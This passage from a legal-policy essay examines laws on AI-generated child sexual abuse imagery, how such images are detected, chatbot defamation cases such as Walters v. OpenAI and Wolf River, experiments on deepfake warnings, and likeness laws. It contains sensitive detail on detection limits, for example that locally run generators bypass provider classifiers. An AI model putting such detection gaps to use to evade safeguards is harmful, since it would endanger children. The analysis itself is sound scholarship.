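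Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision bans computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from a recording of a real minor, but lets most defendants avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make them. The Court had expressed doubts in *Ashcroft* about making a speaker prove that his speech was lawful. The other provision, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, bans obscene depictions of minors of any kind, and prosecutors don't have to show that the minor exists.

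Section 1466A doesn't require an image to be realistic. In March, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction under that section for a hand-drawn cartoon that involved no real person.

| Image | Basis for a US ban | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a real child | *Ferber*: the abuse of the child | A crime, under *Osborne* |
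| Morphed or generated image of an identifiable child | The interests of that child | A crime; *Ashcroft* left the question open, and appeals courts have upheld convictions |
| Wholly generated and obscene | Obscenity | Protected in the one federal appeals court to rule on AI images |
| Wholly generated and not obscene | None that has survived *Ashcroft* | Protected |

### United States v. Anderegg

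The third row of the table comes from a ruling of 25 August 2026. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, then sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge.

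The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld that dismissal. Judge John Lee (2026) wrote in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* controlled the case, and that the judges had concerns about the limits set in those precedents but were not free to change them.

The argument was that *Stanley* protects obscene material because it is in the home, whatever it shows, so it covered Anderegg's files unless a compelling reason excluded them. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court had accepted the protection of real victims as such a reason. But the government conceded, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), that the images in the charges did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one. That left the government with the justifications that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

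Anderegg won only a narrow right. The other charges remained in place, and the Supreme Court has held that the right to keep obscene material at home includes no right to buy, receive or transport it. Someone who has a generated image has normally either made it or obtained it from somebody else, and section 1466A covers both. The ruling therefore protects keeping the file but not most ways of getting it. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether *Stanley* also protects a man who generates such an image at home and never shows it to anyone, because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge.

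The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Lee and Judge Joshua Kolar added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) was still urging the Court to clarify the law.

### The case for treating both alike

Prosecutors have offered much the same reasons for banning generated images since the 1990s. One is that abusers show sexual images to children to persuade them to take part. The Seventh Circuit accepted that this happens, and a generated image may work as well as a recorded one. The Supreme Court replied in *Ashcroft* that a government can't ban material for adults just because children may get hold of it. That reply is easier to accept where another law punishes the grooming itself. Anderegg still faces a charge for sending images to a minor, whether or not he had a right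 to keep them.

Another reason is normalization, the idea that such images encourage people to abuse children. *Ashcroft* left this argument open. The Court said the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse, and would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection". In *Anderegg*, the government repeated its old arguments without adding evidence. The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure covers only people the police had caught, most of them with recordings of real children, and it can't show whether the images led to the conduct or the same interest led to both. An earlier report by the Commission concluded that most research did not find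 that viewing such material causes offences in people without other risk factors.

The government also argued that generated images sustain the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible because few people would risk prison for abusing a child if a legal substitute sold just as well. That reasoning assumes that buyers don't care whether the images are real. Some may want real images because the abuse happened. If so, generated images would neither replace real ones nor obviously increase demand for them.

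The use of abuse images to train AI models provides an argument for a ban that the Court could not have considered in 2002. Lee and Kolar cited Sobel's observation that a major dataset for training image generators had contained hundreds of abuse images. If a model learned from recordings of abuse, its output depends partly on the abuse of real victims, and demand for better models could create demand for more recordings. This argument comes closest to the reasoning of *Ferber*. But finding such images in a dataset does not establish that a given output depended on them, since a few hundred pictures among billions may have contributed nothing to it. A ban on this basis would also depend on the model's history, which neither a detector nor a watermark can reveal from the picture. The argument is much stronger against somebody who deliberately trains a model on recordings of a known victim.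 The pictures the model makes of her show an identifiable child and belong in the second row of the table.

The remaining argument is that if nobody can distinguish generated images from recordings, defendants can always claim that their images are generated. The Court answered that lawful speech doesn't lose protection because it resembles unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately that the government might have a compelling interest in banning some lawful images if technology began to prevent prosecutions over real ones. *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images* (von Spakovsky and Peluso, 2026) proposes a new ban on possession based on that opinion.

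Thomas noted in 2002 that the government could not name any defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that his images were computer-generated. A government relying on his reasoning now would need to produce such cases, or at least prosecutions that it had abandoned for this reason. The constitutional case for banning images that record no real abuse therefore weakens as experts get better at identifying those that do.

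### Pseudo-photographs and the EU ban

English law avoids the problem of proof by making guilt depend on appearance. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. The maximum sentences are ten years in prison for making a pseudo-photograph and five for possessing one, the same as for a photograph. A separate 2009 offence covers possessing drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

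A prosecutor in London therefore doesn't need to know whether a child posed for the picture. An "AI-generated" label shouldn't help the picture's owner. If he persuaded the court that the label kept the picture from appearing to be a photograph, he might be guilty of the 2009 offence instead.

The EU regulates both sexual images of children and the AI systems that make them. A 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise these images, and its definition includes realistic images of children who do not exist. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(bb) of the AI Act has also banned certain AI systems that generate or manipulate material meeting that definition. The conditions for providers are like those in the parallel ban on sexual images of adults, except that consent is not a defence. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the international hotline network INHOPE, notes a limited defence for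 people who act with legal authority, which can cover criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. Developers need this defence for testing because they have to try to make a model produce illegal images to find out whether it will.

The directive raises a question similar to the one in *Anderegg*. It allows member states to exempt realistic images that someone made and kept solely for private use, if there was no risk of the images spreading. The exemption does not apply if the maker used images of actual children's abuse to produce them. Someone who used a model trained on such images might therefore lose the exemption, although the drafters wrote the clause in 2011 and cannot have had training data in mind. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised directive that deals expressly with AI-generated material, but it still needs formal adoption.

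These European laws treat the harm as coming from what an image shows. Whether they are right to do so depends on arguments that the American courts found unproven, but a legislature not bound by the First Amendment can reasonably act on weaker evidence, since banning photorealistic sexual images of children loses little of value. The approach is harder to defend when applied to drawings, which nobody will mistake for evidence of a crime and which some artists have serious reasons to make.

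### Proving that a child was real

Under US law, an image's origin affects both the offence charged and the sentence. Producing a recording of abuse carries a minimum of 15 years in prison for a first offence, while producing an obscene generated image carries a minimum of five. At least in the Seventh Circuit, possessing an obscene generated image at home may not be a crime, whereas possessing a recording is.

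A detector can contribute to that decision, but its value as evidence falls as generated images become more common. Suppose that a detector labels 95 percent of recordings "recorded" and makes the same mistake with 10 percent of generated images. Let *g* be the share of generated images among those it examines. The probability that an image labelled "recorded" is a recording is then

0.95(1 − *g*) / (0.95(1 − *g*) + 0.10*g*)

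With *g* at 10 percent, the probability is 98.8 percent. It drops to 90.5 percent when half the images are generated, and to 51.4 percent when nine in ten are. A jury would then have far more reason to doubt the detector's result, even though its error rates haven't changed.

Prosecutors rarely have to rely on a detector alone. A person charged with possessing a large collection can be convicted on one image, so prosecutors can choose the image with the strongest evidence that it is real. If police have already identified the child, that settles whether the image is real. A match with a hash list can also help. These lists do not record how an image was made, but an image whose fingerprint was added in 2012 cannot have come from a generator released ten years later.

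Evidence that an image is generated can also come from outside the file. In *Anderegg*, Meta noticed that an image looked computer-generated, but the stronger evidence was in the account's message history, where the user explained to the boy how he had made the images.

Another part of the PROTECT Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Williams* (2008), makes it a crime merely to advertise generated images as recordings of real children. Because this offence depends on what people are led to believe about the images' origin, an honest "AI-generated" label could be a defence to it, but not to a charge under section 1466A.

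### Why hash lists miss new images

Platforms find most known abuse images by matching their hashes against shared lists that analysts at hotlines and reporting centres compile. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta published for general use, has 256 bits, and under the usual setting two images match if they differ in at most 31 bits. Two unrelated images would differ in about 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8 if the bits were independent. A difference of 31 bits would then be about 12 standard deviations below that average, so false matches are rare.

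The method depends on repetition. If an image turns up *n* times and an analyst adds it to the list after the first, matching can catch at most the other *n* − 1 appearances, a share of

(*n* − 1) / *n*

Fingerprint matching can catch copies of an image once it has been found and added to a list. If a recording is listed after its first appearance and turns up 1,000 times over the years, matching can catch 99.9 percent of those appearances, but it can't catch an image that appears only once. A generator can produce a different image for every request, so an offender who once collected copies of old images can now have a supply of new ones that are not on any list. Generated images that do circulate are as easy to match as recordings, because the fingerprint depends only on the pixels.

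The volume of reports makes new images a serious problem. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives the reports that US companies must make, got roughly 36.2 million in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Only about 4,700 of those concerned generative AI, but the number rose to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon made the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding known abuse images in data collected for training AI. Most of that increase therefore reflects old images that hash matching caught, and is weak evidence of how many new ones people generated.

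Figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, are a better guide because its analysts assess the material itself. They found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Part of the rise could come from where the analysts looked, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 200-fold increase in a year when video generators improved so much.

Classifiers can flag images that are not on any list by estimating whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it looks like a child. As in the Grok study, there are many false alarms because the images being sought are rare. If 100 of 10 million daily uploads are new abuse images, and a classifier finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everything else, moderators will receive about 10,000 innocent pictures along with the 90. Many will be family photographs of children in the bath or at the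 beach. A person has to review the flags before anyone loses an account or the police become involved.

Age is the least certain part of the estimate. A classifier can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and a generated person has no actual age. English law relies on the impression the image gives, which is roughly what a classifier estimates. The American rule on recordings depends on the person's actual age when the recording was made, so someone has to identify that person.

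Classifiers work better inside an image generator. The provider doesn't have to consider consent and can accept many false alarms, since wrongly refusing to generate a picture of a child at the beach does the user very little harm. But someone who runs a model on his own computer, as Anderegg allegedly did, can avoid these classifiers. Platforms then have to catch the images as people share them. In the EU, the law that lets platforms voluntarily scan private messages for such material is temporary and, according to INHOPE, applies until 3 April 2028.

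### Finding children who are being abused

Detecting which images are generated helps investigators regardless of what the law prohibits. A new recording may show a child who is still being abused, and police search it for clues to where she is. Time they spend looking for a child who doesn't exist leaves them less time to find real ones. The National Center has warned that generated images strain police resources and make real victims harder to identify, and Lee and Kolar cited that warning as a reason for the Supreme Court to revisit the subject.

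Labeling a recording "generated" is a far worse mistake than labeling a generated image "recorded". Suppose that police receive 10,000 new images, of which 2,000 are recordings, and use the detector described above. It labels 2,700 images "recorded", including 1,900 of the recordings, and labels the other 7,300 "generated", including the remaining 100 recordings. If investigators closed those 7,300 cases, they would abandon the children in 100 recordings. If they instead start with the 2,700, they reach 95 percent of the recordings after examining 27 percent of the images, and can still examine the rest. A detector is therefore useful for deciding which images to examine first, but it is too unreliable to justify leaving the others unexamined.

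Offenders can also exploit a rule that gives generated images the lowest priority. Lee and Kolar cited a warning that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated. An offender might add a visible stamp or a forged watermark, so police should give such a mark little weight unless other evidence supports it, such as the provider's log of the request.

Even a generated image can lead police to a child who needs help. If it shows an identifiable girl, whoever made it had photographs of her and may know her. She may be in no physical danger, or that person may be a relative who is also abusing her. Police can't tell which from the image, so they have to find her and ask.

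## Defamation by chatbots and fabricated video

A legislature can ban a sexual image of a child for what it shows, but it can't ban the sentence "This accountant went to prison for fraud", because that is true of some accountants. If a chatbot writes the sentence about an accountant who has never been in court, he may have a claim for defamation, depending partly on how readers understand the words.

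### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact about a person, made to someone else with some degree of fault, that damages the person's reputation. The details vary between jurisdictions. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court ruling over Google's chatbots, lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the claimant, carry a meaning the third party would recognise as defamatory, and cause injury. American courts may presume injury from some accusations, such as that the person committed a serious crime.

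Fault is the hardest element to apply to a chatbot. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, but nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

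American websites can often avoid this question because a federal law, Section 230, protects them from liability for what other people post. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that this protection doesn't extend to AI-generated text. A chatbot's false sentence about the accountant may not come from anyone else's post.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first of these lawsuits to reach a judgment on the evidence arose from a false summary that ChatGPT gave the journalist Fred Riehl in 2023. Riehl had asked it to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he gave it, but after further questions it produced a summary in which the foundation's suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The foundation had made no such accusation. Riehl did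 not believe the summary, and he had reason to be suspicious because he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen. He established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds.

The first concerned the statement's meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives Georgia's test as whether readers could reasonably understand the statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge applied that test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated notices that ChatGPT can be wrong, and he knew from experience that it invents things. AEI, a Washington think tank, recounts that ChatGPT had also told him in this conversation that it could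 not access the internet or the complaint, and that it had no information about the period in which the foundation filed the complaint.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this standard would impose liability without fault, because no developer, however careful, could operate a language model under it. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The judge also treated him as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying on an expert for OpenAI who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Walters did not call an expert to dispute that.

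The claim also failed on damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm, and he had not requested a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

This case is a poor guide to others because the claimant was likely to lose under almost any rule about disclaimers. The person who read the output doubted it, and the claimant had no losses and no expert. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observed that if OpenAI's disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, there would be little point in bringing any such case. He also doubted that industry practice is a useful standard of care, because OpenAI is large enough to set it.

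### False summaries in search results

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees, has a stronger claim on the points where Walters failed. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

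The claim appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and places above the ordinary search results. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes the claim that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The summary cited sources, but the company alleged that they did not support it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reported that Google's search box also suggested phrases about a settlement when executives typed the company's name. A customer who used Google to check the summary could therefore have found what looked like confirmation.

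Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success and sued in March 2025. It is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota state court. If the allegations are right, customers believed the statement and cancelled contracts, and the company can count how many it lost.

A German court has ruled in a similar dispute. People who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's search box had suggested, received an AI Overview. It first said that the company was "known for dubious business practices", then listed features of the supposed fraud, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The software had confused the publishers with other companies. UTS (2026) explained that Google relied on German case law that protects search engines from liability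 for listing other people's content until someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

The Munich court rejected that defence. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court reasoned that the software had combined material from several pages into an answer with a structure none of them had. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

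In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a third case against Google go ahead. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had complained in 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist.

Starbuck's lawsuit lists 22 later statements by Google's AI, including that he had sexually abused a teenager in a youth group and that he had been convicted of assault. He alleges that all 22 are fabricated, and Google does not claim that they are true.

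The ruling decides little, because at this stage a Delaware claimant only has to show that the claim could possibly succeed, even if success isn't probable. Starbuck's evidence that the statements reached other people included a chatbot response stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a chatbot he accused of lying. Judge Meghan Adams accepted that the figure might be right and left it for later evidence. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

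Other disputes have ended without a ruling on these questions. According to Haynes Boone, Starbuck's earlier suit over a Meta chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 settled after four months.

### What a general warning changes

Google's help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes, and Google argued in Delaware that such warnings prevent any reasonable person from relying on its chatbots. Adams would not rule on this without evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were and who saw them. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the approach in *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

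Walters had attacked the same defence. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Someone who repeats a damaging rumour usually can't escape liability by adding that it may be wrong, because listeners still hear the rumour.

A general warning also leaves most of the damage in place, since people act on accusations they only half believe. Suppose that the accountant charges $500 less than an equally good competitor, and that hiring a fraudster would cost a client $20,000. If *p* is the probability that the accusation is true, the client should stay only if

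*p* × $20,000 < $500

which means that *p* must be below 2.5 percent. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would have to persuade the client that this accusation was almost certainly one of them. Few notices could do that, and a chatbot that was wrong so often would have few users.

The notice also appears under every answer, true or false, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. Riehl's warnings, however, included a statement that ChatGPT could not open the complaint, which gave him a reason to distrust its summary of that document. Courts have good reason to give such specific warnings weight, though it may be fair to ask the developer why its product still wrote the summary.

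General warnings arguably deserve some weight too. AEI argued that the *Walters* outcome encourages companies to be open about errors. A reader who has seen the notice also has less excuse for repeating an accusation unchecked. But a customer choosing a solar installer has no duty to investigate and can choose another company.

### Why marks and classifiers miss false statements

A watermark would have given Wolf River's customers no new information, because the summary already appeared under the name "AI Overview". They knew an AI had written it but believed its false claim about the attorney general.

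Marks can help when someone copies a chatbot's sentence into an email or a post without mentioning where it came from, but one sentence is usually too short for a text watermark to be reliable. A provider's log or a signed transcript of the conversation would be better evidence. Starbuck still has to prove which statements reached which people, and such records could show this.

An output classifier can recognise that a sentence accuses a named person of a crime, but it cannot tell from the words alone whether the accusation is true. Similar names make this harder, because an accusation that is true of one person can be attached to another. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, which went to arbitration, the claimant complained that Bing had mixed his biography with that of a man with nearly the same name who had gone to prison for trying to join the Taliban.

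Blocking every accusation a chatbot makes would prevent false ones but also withhold much useful information. Suppose a chatbot writes a million accusing sentences a month about named people, and 98 percent are true. Blocking them all would prevent 20,000 false accusations and suppress 980,000 true ones, including answers about convicted fraudsters that a careful client would want to read.

### Source checks, blocked names and corrections

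A classifier is more useful as the first stage of a source check. Once it finds an accusation, other software can retrieve the cited pages and test whether they exist, concern the same person and support the claim. If that check caught 90 percent of the false accusations above and wrongly rejected 5 percent of the true ones, it would leave 2,000 false sentences and suppress 49,000 true ones. Those figures are invented, but they show why checking sources is better than blocking the whole category.

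The check would probably have helped in the solar and publishing cases, where the sources reportedly did not support the claim or concerned other companies. It makes answers slower and more expensive, but only the small share that accuse somebody. It also lets through any falsehood that appears in a source.

Providers can instead block a person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. A block is quick and reliable, but it affects everyone who shares the name and removes true information along with false. It would be a poor remedy for Wolf River, which wants customers to find it.

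A narrower block would cover only the false claim, such as any statement that the attorney general had sued Wolf River. The provider would have to recognise paraphrases and review the block periodically, because it would hide true news if the attorney general later did sue.

Correction after notice is usually the first remedy people ask for. It is harder for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because there is no single article to amend and the software generates a new answer each time. In the Munich case, the publishers sent a formal warning, but a search in February 2026 still returned much the same accusation, according to PPC Land. Correction can work, though. Search Engine Journal reported that an AI Overview that tied the musician Ashley MacIsaac to criminal offences no longer appears, although his lawsuit alleges that he had already lost a concert because of it.

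A provider can test a correction by asking the same kind of question many times. If the false claim appears in none of *n* independent answers, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the provider could be reasonably sure that fewer than one answer in 1,000 repeats the claim. With 200,000 searches a year, that still allows up to 200 false answers, and real users may phrase their questions differently from the tests.

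Notice also makes fault easier to prove. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams found it possible that the people responsible for the chatbots had learned of the falsehoods from those letters and done nothing, which could be evidence of actual malice.

Guilty people may send notices too, and as with the 48-hour takedown duty, refusing a request is riskier for the company than granting it. Asking for evidence would reduce the abuse. Wolf River could point to court records that show no such lawsuit, but an individual often can't document that something never happened.

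### Parody and fabricated recordings

Unlike a chatbot's false claim, a fabricated video harms a reputation by misleading viewers about where it came from. If viewers mistake a deepfake of the accountant admitting to fraud for a real recording, they believe a false statement of fact, that he said those words. An honest label identifying the video as fabricated directly contradicts that belief, whereas a notice that chatbots make errors does not directly contradict a chatbot's specific claim.

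A libel claim can depend on whether the audience takes a depiction as fact, as it did in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. The magazine published a fake interview with Jerry Falwell that imitated liqueur advertisements in which celebrities discussed their "first time". Small print at the foot of the page identified it as a parody, not to be taken seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have understood the page as describing facts, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

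The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a publication causes without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Otherwise, a jury could punish a political cartoonist for being cruel, even though political cartoons are often meant to be cruel.

The small print protected the magazine, but so did the story, which was too absurd to believe. A realistic video of an accountant admitting to fraud is believable, so viewers must rely almost entirely on its label to know it is fabricated. They may never see the label if someone crops it out.

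Even a visible "AI-generated" label disclaims less than the magazine's small print did, because it means only that no camera recorded the scene, not that the scene never happened. News programmes use actors to re-enact real crimes, so viewers could take a labelled video of the accountant pocketing a client's money for a re-enactment. If the video implies that he really stole, the label does not make the implication true. "This never happened" would be a better notice, provided that whoever adds it knows the facts.

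Defamation claims over images that openly come from an AI system are hard to prove when viewers know the images are fabricated. In January 2026 a woman brought a class action against xAI over sexualised images that Grok made from photographs she had posted on X. According to Quinn Emanuel, her defamation claim is that the images gave a false impression of the women in them. That is hard to show for viewers who watched Grok make the picture, but easier for people who saw a copy elsewhere.

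### Viewers who were warned about a fake confession

The law tends to assume that labels work, so that a viewer who knows a confession is fake gives it no weight. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this assumption with the fictional official's 60-second bribery confession, described at the start. They randomly assigned American participants to different versions of the video and different warnings. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

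Viewers then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, those who had read that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The averages differed by almost one standard deviation of individual ratings (effect size *d* = 0.96).

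The second experiment, with 275 participants, tested a specific warning about this video separately from a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table gives the average guilt ratings. The control group's average was −0.29.

| Video shown | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63 percent. The remaining difference had an effect size of 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.05. The interval excludes zero but is wide, so we can be more confident that a difference remained than about how large it was.

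The bottom row shows that a false notice calling the real recording a deepfake made viewers less sure that a guilty man was guilty. The general reminder also lowered ratings for the real recording, although it did not make viewers significantly more likely to think that either video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders for that reason. The result also suggests that general notices about chatbot errors may affect readers, but partly by making them doubt true statements.

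A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a deepfake of a different kind of confession, in which a vegan influencer admits that someone saw her eating meat. Without a warning, 49 of 56 viewers believed her guilty because of the video, compared with 28 of 50 who received a specific warning. Because this experiment had no control version, it is a better measure of how much the warning reduced the video's influence than of how much influence remained.

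Some warned viewers may have doubted the warning. Of the 50 in the third experiment, only 30 thought the video was a deepfake, and half of those still relied on it. When Clark and Lewandowsky sorted the answers, they grouped "maybe" with "probably" and "definitely", so some of the 30 may have been only half convinced. A viewer who is 70 percent sure that a video is fake has some reason to suspect the person in it. If she would otherwise put the chance of guilt at 10 percent, and would treat a real confession as conclusive, she should now put it at

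0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37 percent

That justifies more suspicion, but not a guilty verdict. Partial doubt about the warning can therefore explain only part of the result. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain another part.

Warned viewers in the first experiment were also much more inclined than the control group to call the official unsuitable for public office, with an effect size of 1.02. For a defamation claimant, this measure matters more than the verdict on guilt, because people can lose a job or an election without proof that they are guilty.

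*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, by Emily Spearing and colleagues, tested a deepfake accusation rather than a confession. Each of its two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false lowered the politician's guilt ratings in both experiments, but they stayed higher than among participants who had seen no video.

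In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did, accounting for about 10 percent of the variation, compared with 6 percent for the warning. That is odd, since a witness who does not exist has no reputation. Even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

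Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, and that people keep using the false account if nothing replaces it. If so, the accountant would do better to show who made the video and why than to rely on a label, though he may not know either.

The damage to a person's reputation may fade on its own. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks reduced belief in fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the ill feeling had gone by the end of the week, though a person could still lose a client in that time.

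Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Removal protects the accountant better than a label does, but a rule removing every labelled deepfake would also remove video equivalents of the Falwell parody. A narrower rule could cover realistic videos that falsely show an identifiable person committing or admitting to a crime, with an exception for evident satire. Whoever enforced that rule would still have to find out whether the accusation was false.

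## Impersonation of a face or a voice

Suppose a fabricated video shows the accountant recommending a good savings app. He probably has no claim for defamation, because nobody thinks less of him. But he can still object that viewers wrongly believe he recommended the app, and that a stranger used his face and voice without asking.

People use "impersonation" for two wrongs, deceiving viewers with a fake video and using a person's likeness (their recognisable face or voice) without consent. The deception is provenance-defined and would disappear if every viewer knew that the video was fake, but the lack of consent would remain. Likeness laws differ in which of these wrongs they address. A good way to tell is to check whether a law accepts a clear label as a defence.

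### Laws that require consent

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives everyone a property right in their voice and likeness. It covers a simulated voice as well as a real one if listeners can readily identify whose it is. Anyone who makes such a voice available to the public, knowing that the person it belongs to did not authorise it, can be liable even if nobody is fooled. A label reading "AI clone, not approved by the singer" would be no defence and would help prove that the publisher knew the use was unauthorised. The Act exempts satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them.

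New York used to let producers put a digital replica of a dead performer in a film without the family's consent, unless the public was likely to think the family had authorised it. A conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and advertisements was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025 the state removed the "likely to deceive" condition, so producers now need consent even with a disclaimer. Parody and satire remain exempt. The law used to protect audiences from being misled about consent, and now it gives heirs control over the likeness. That control is harder to justify than a living person's, because heirs may want uses the performer would have refused.

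The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It would let people sue when others publish, without authorisation, "digital replicas" of them, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. The bill expressly rules out the defence that a disclaimer identified the replica as unauthorised or AI-generated. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), and reported an amended text to the full Senate six days later. Weld (2026) reported in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns, which they expected to resolve before a full vote.

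Denmark introduced its bill in October 2026. It would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The government's 2025 draft required consent before anyone shared a realistic imitation of a person, and labelling the imitation as AI-generated doesn't replace that consent. But a label could help a satirist show that a video isn't misinformation.

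| Law or bill | Main wrong it addresses | Is a clear label a defence? | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Use without consent | No | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it |
| New York, deceased performers, before December 2025 | Deception about consent | Yes | Exempt |
| New York, deceased performers, now | Use without consent | No | Exempt |
| NO FAKES Act, as reported in June 2026 | Use without consent | No, expressly | Exempt if genuine and not sexually explicit |
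| Denmark, October 2026 bill | Use without consent | Probably not | Exempt unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |

### How the NO FAKES Act would work

Deception still matters in the Senate bill's exemption for documentary and biographical films. Such a film may show a replica of a real person without consent, unless it gives the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. A film-maker who labels a recreated speech could therefore use the label as evidence that the exemption applies, even though the label is no defence by itself.

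The committee also changed how the bill describes the wrong. The May version often referred to an "unauthorized digital replica", and the June version refers to the unauthorised use of a digital replica. The June wording is more accurate because the same clip can be unlawful in an advertisement and lawful in a news report about that advertisement.

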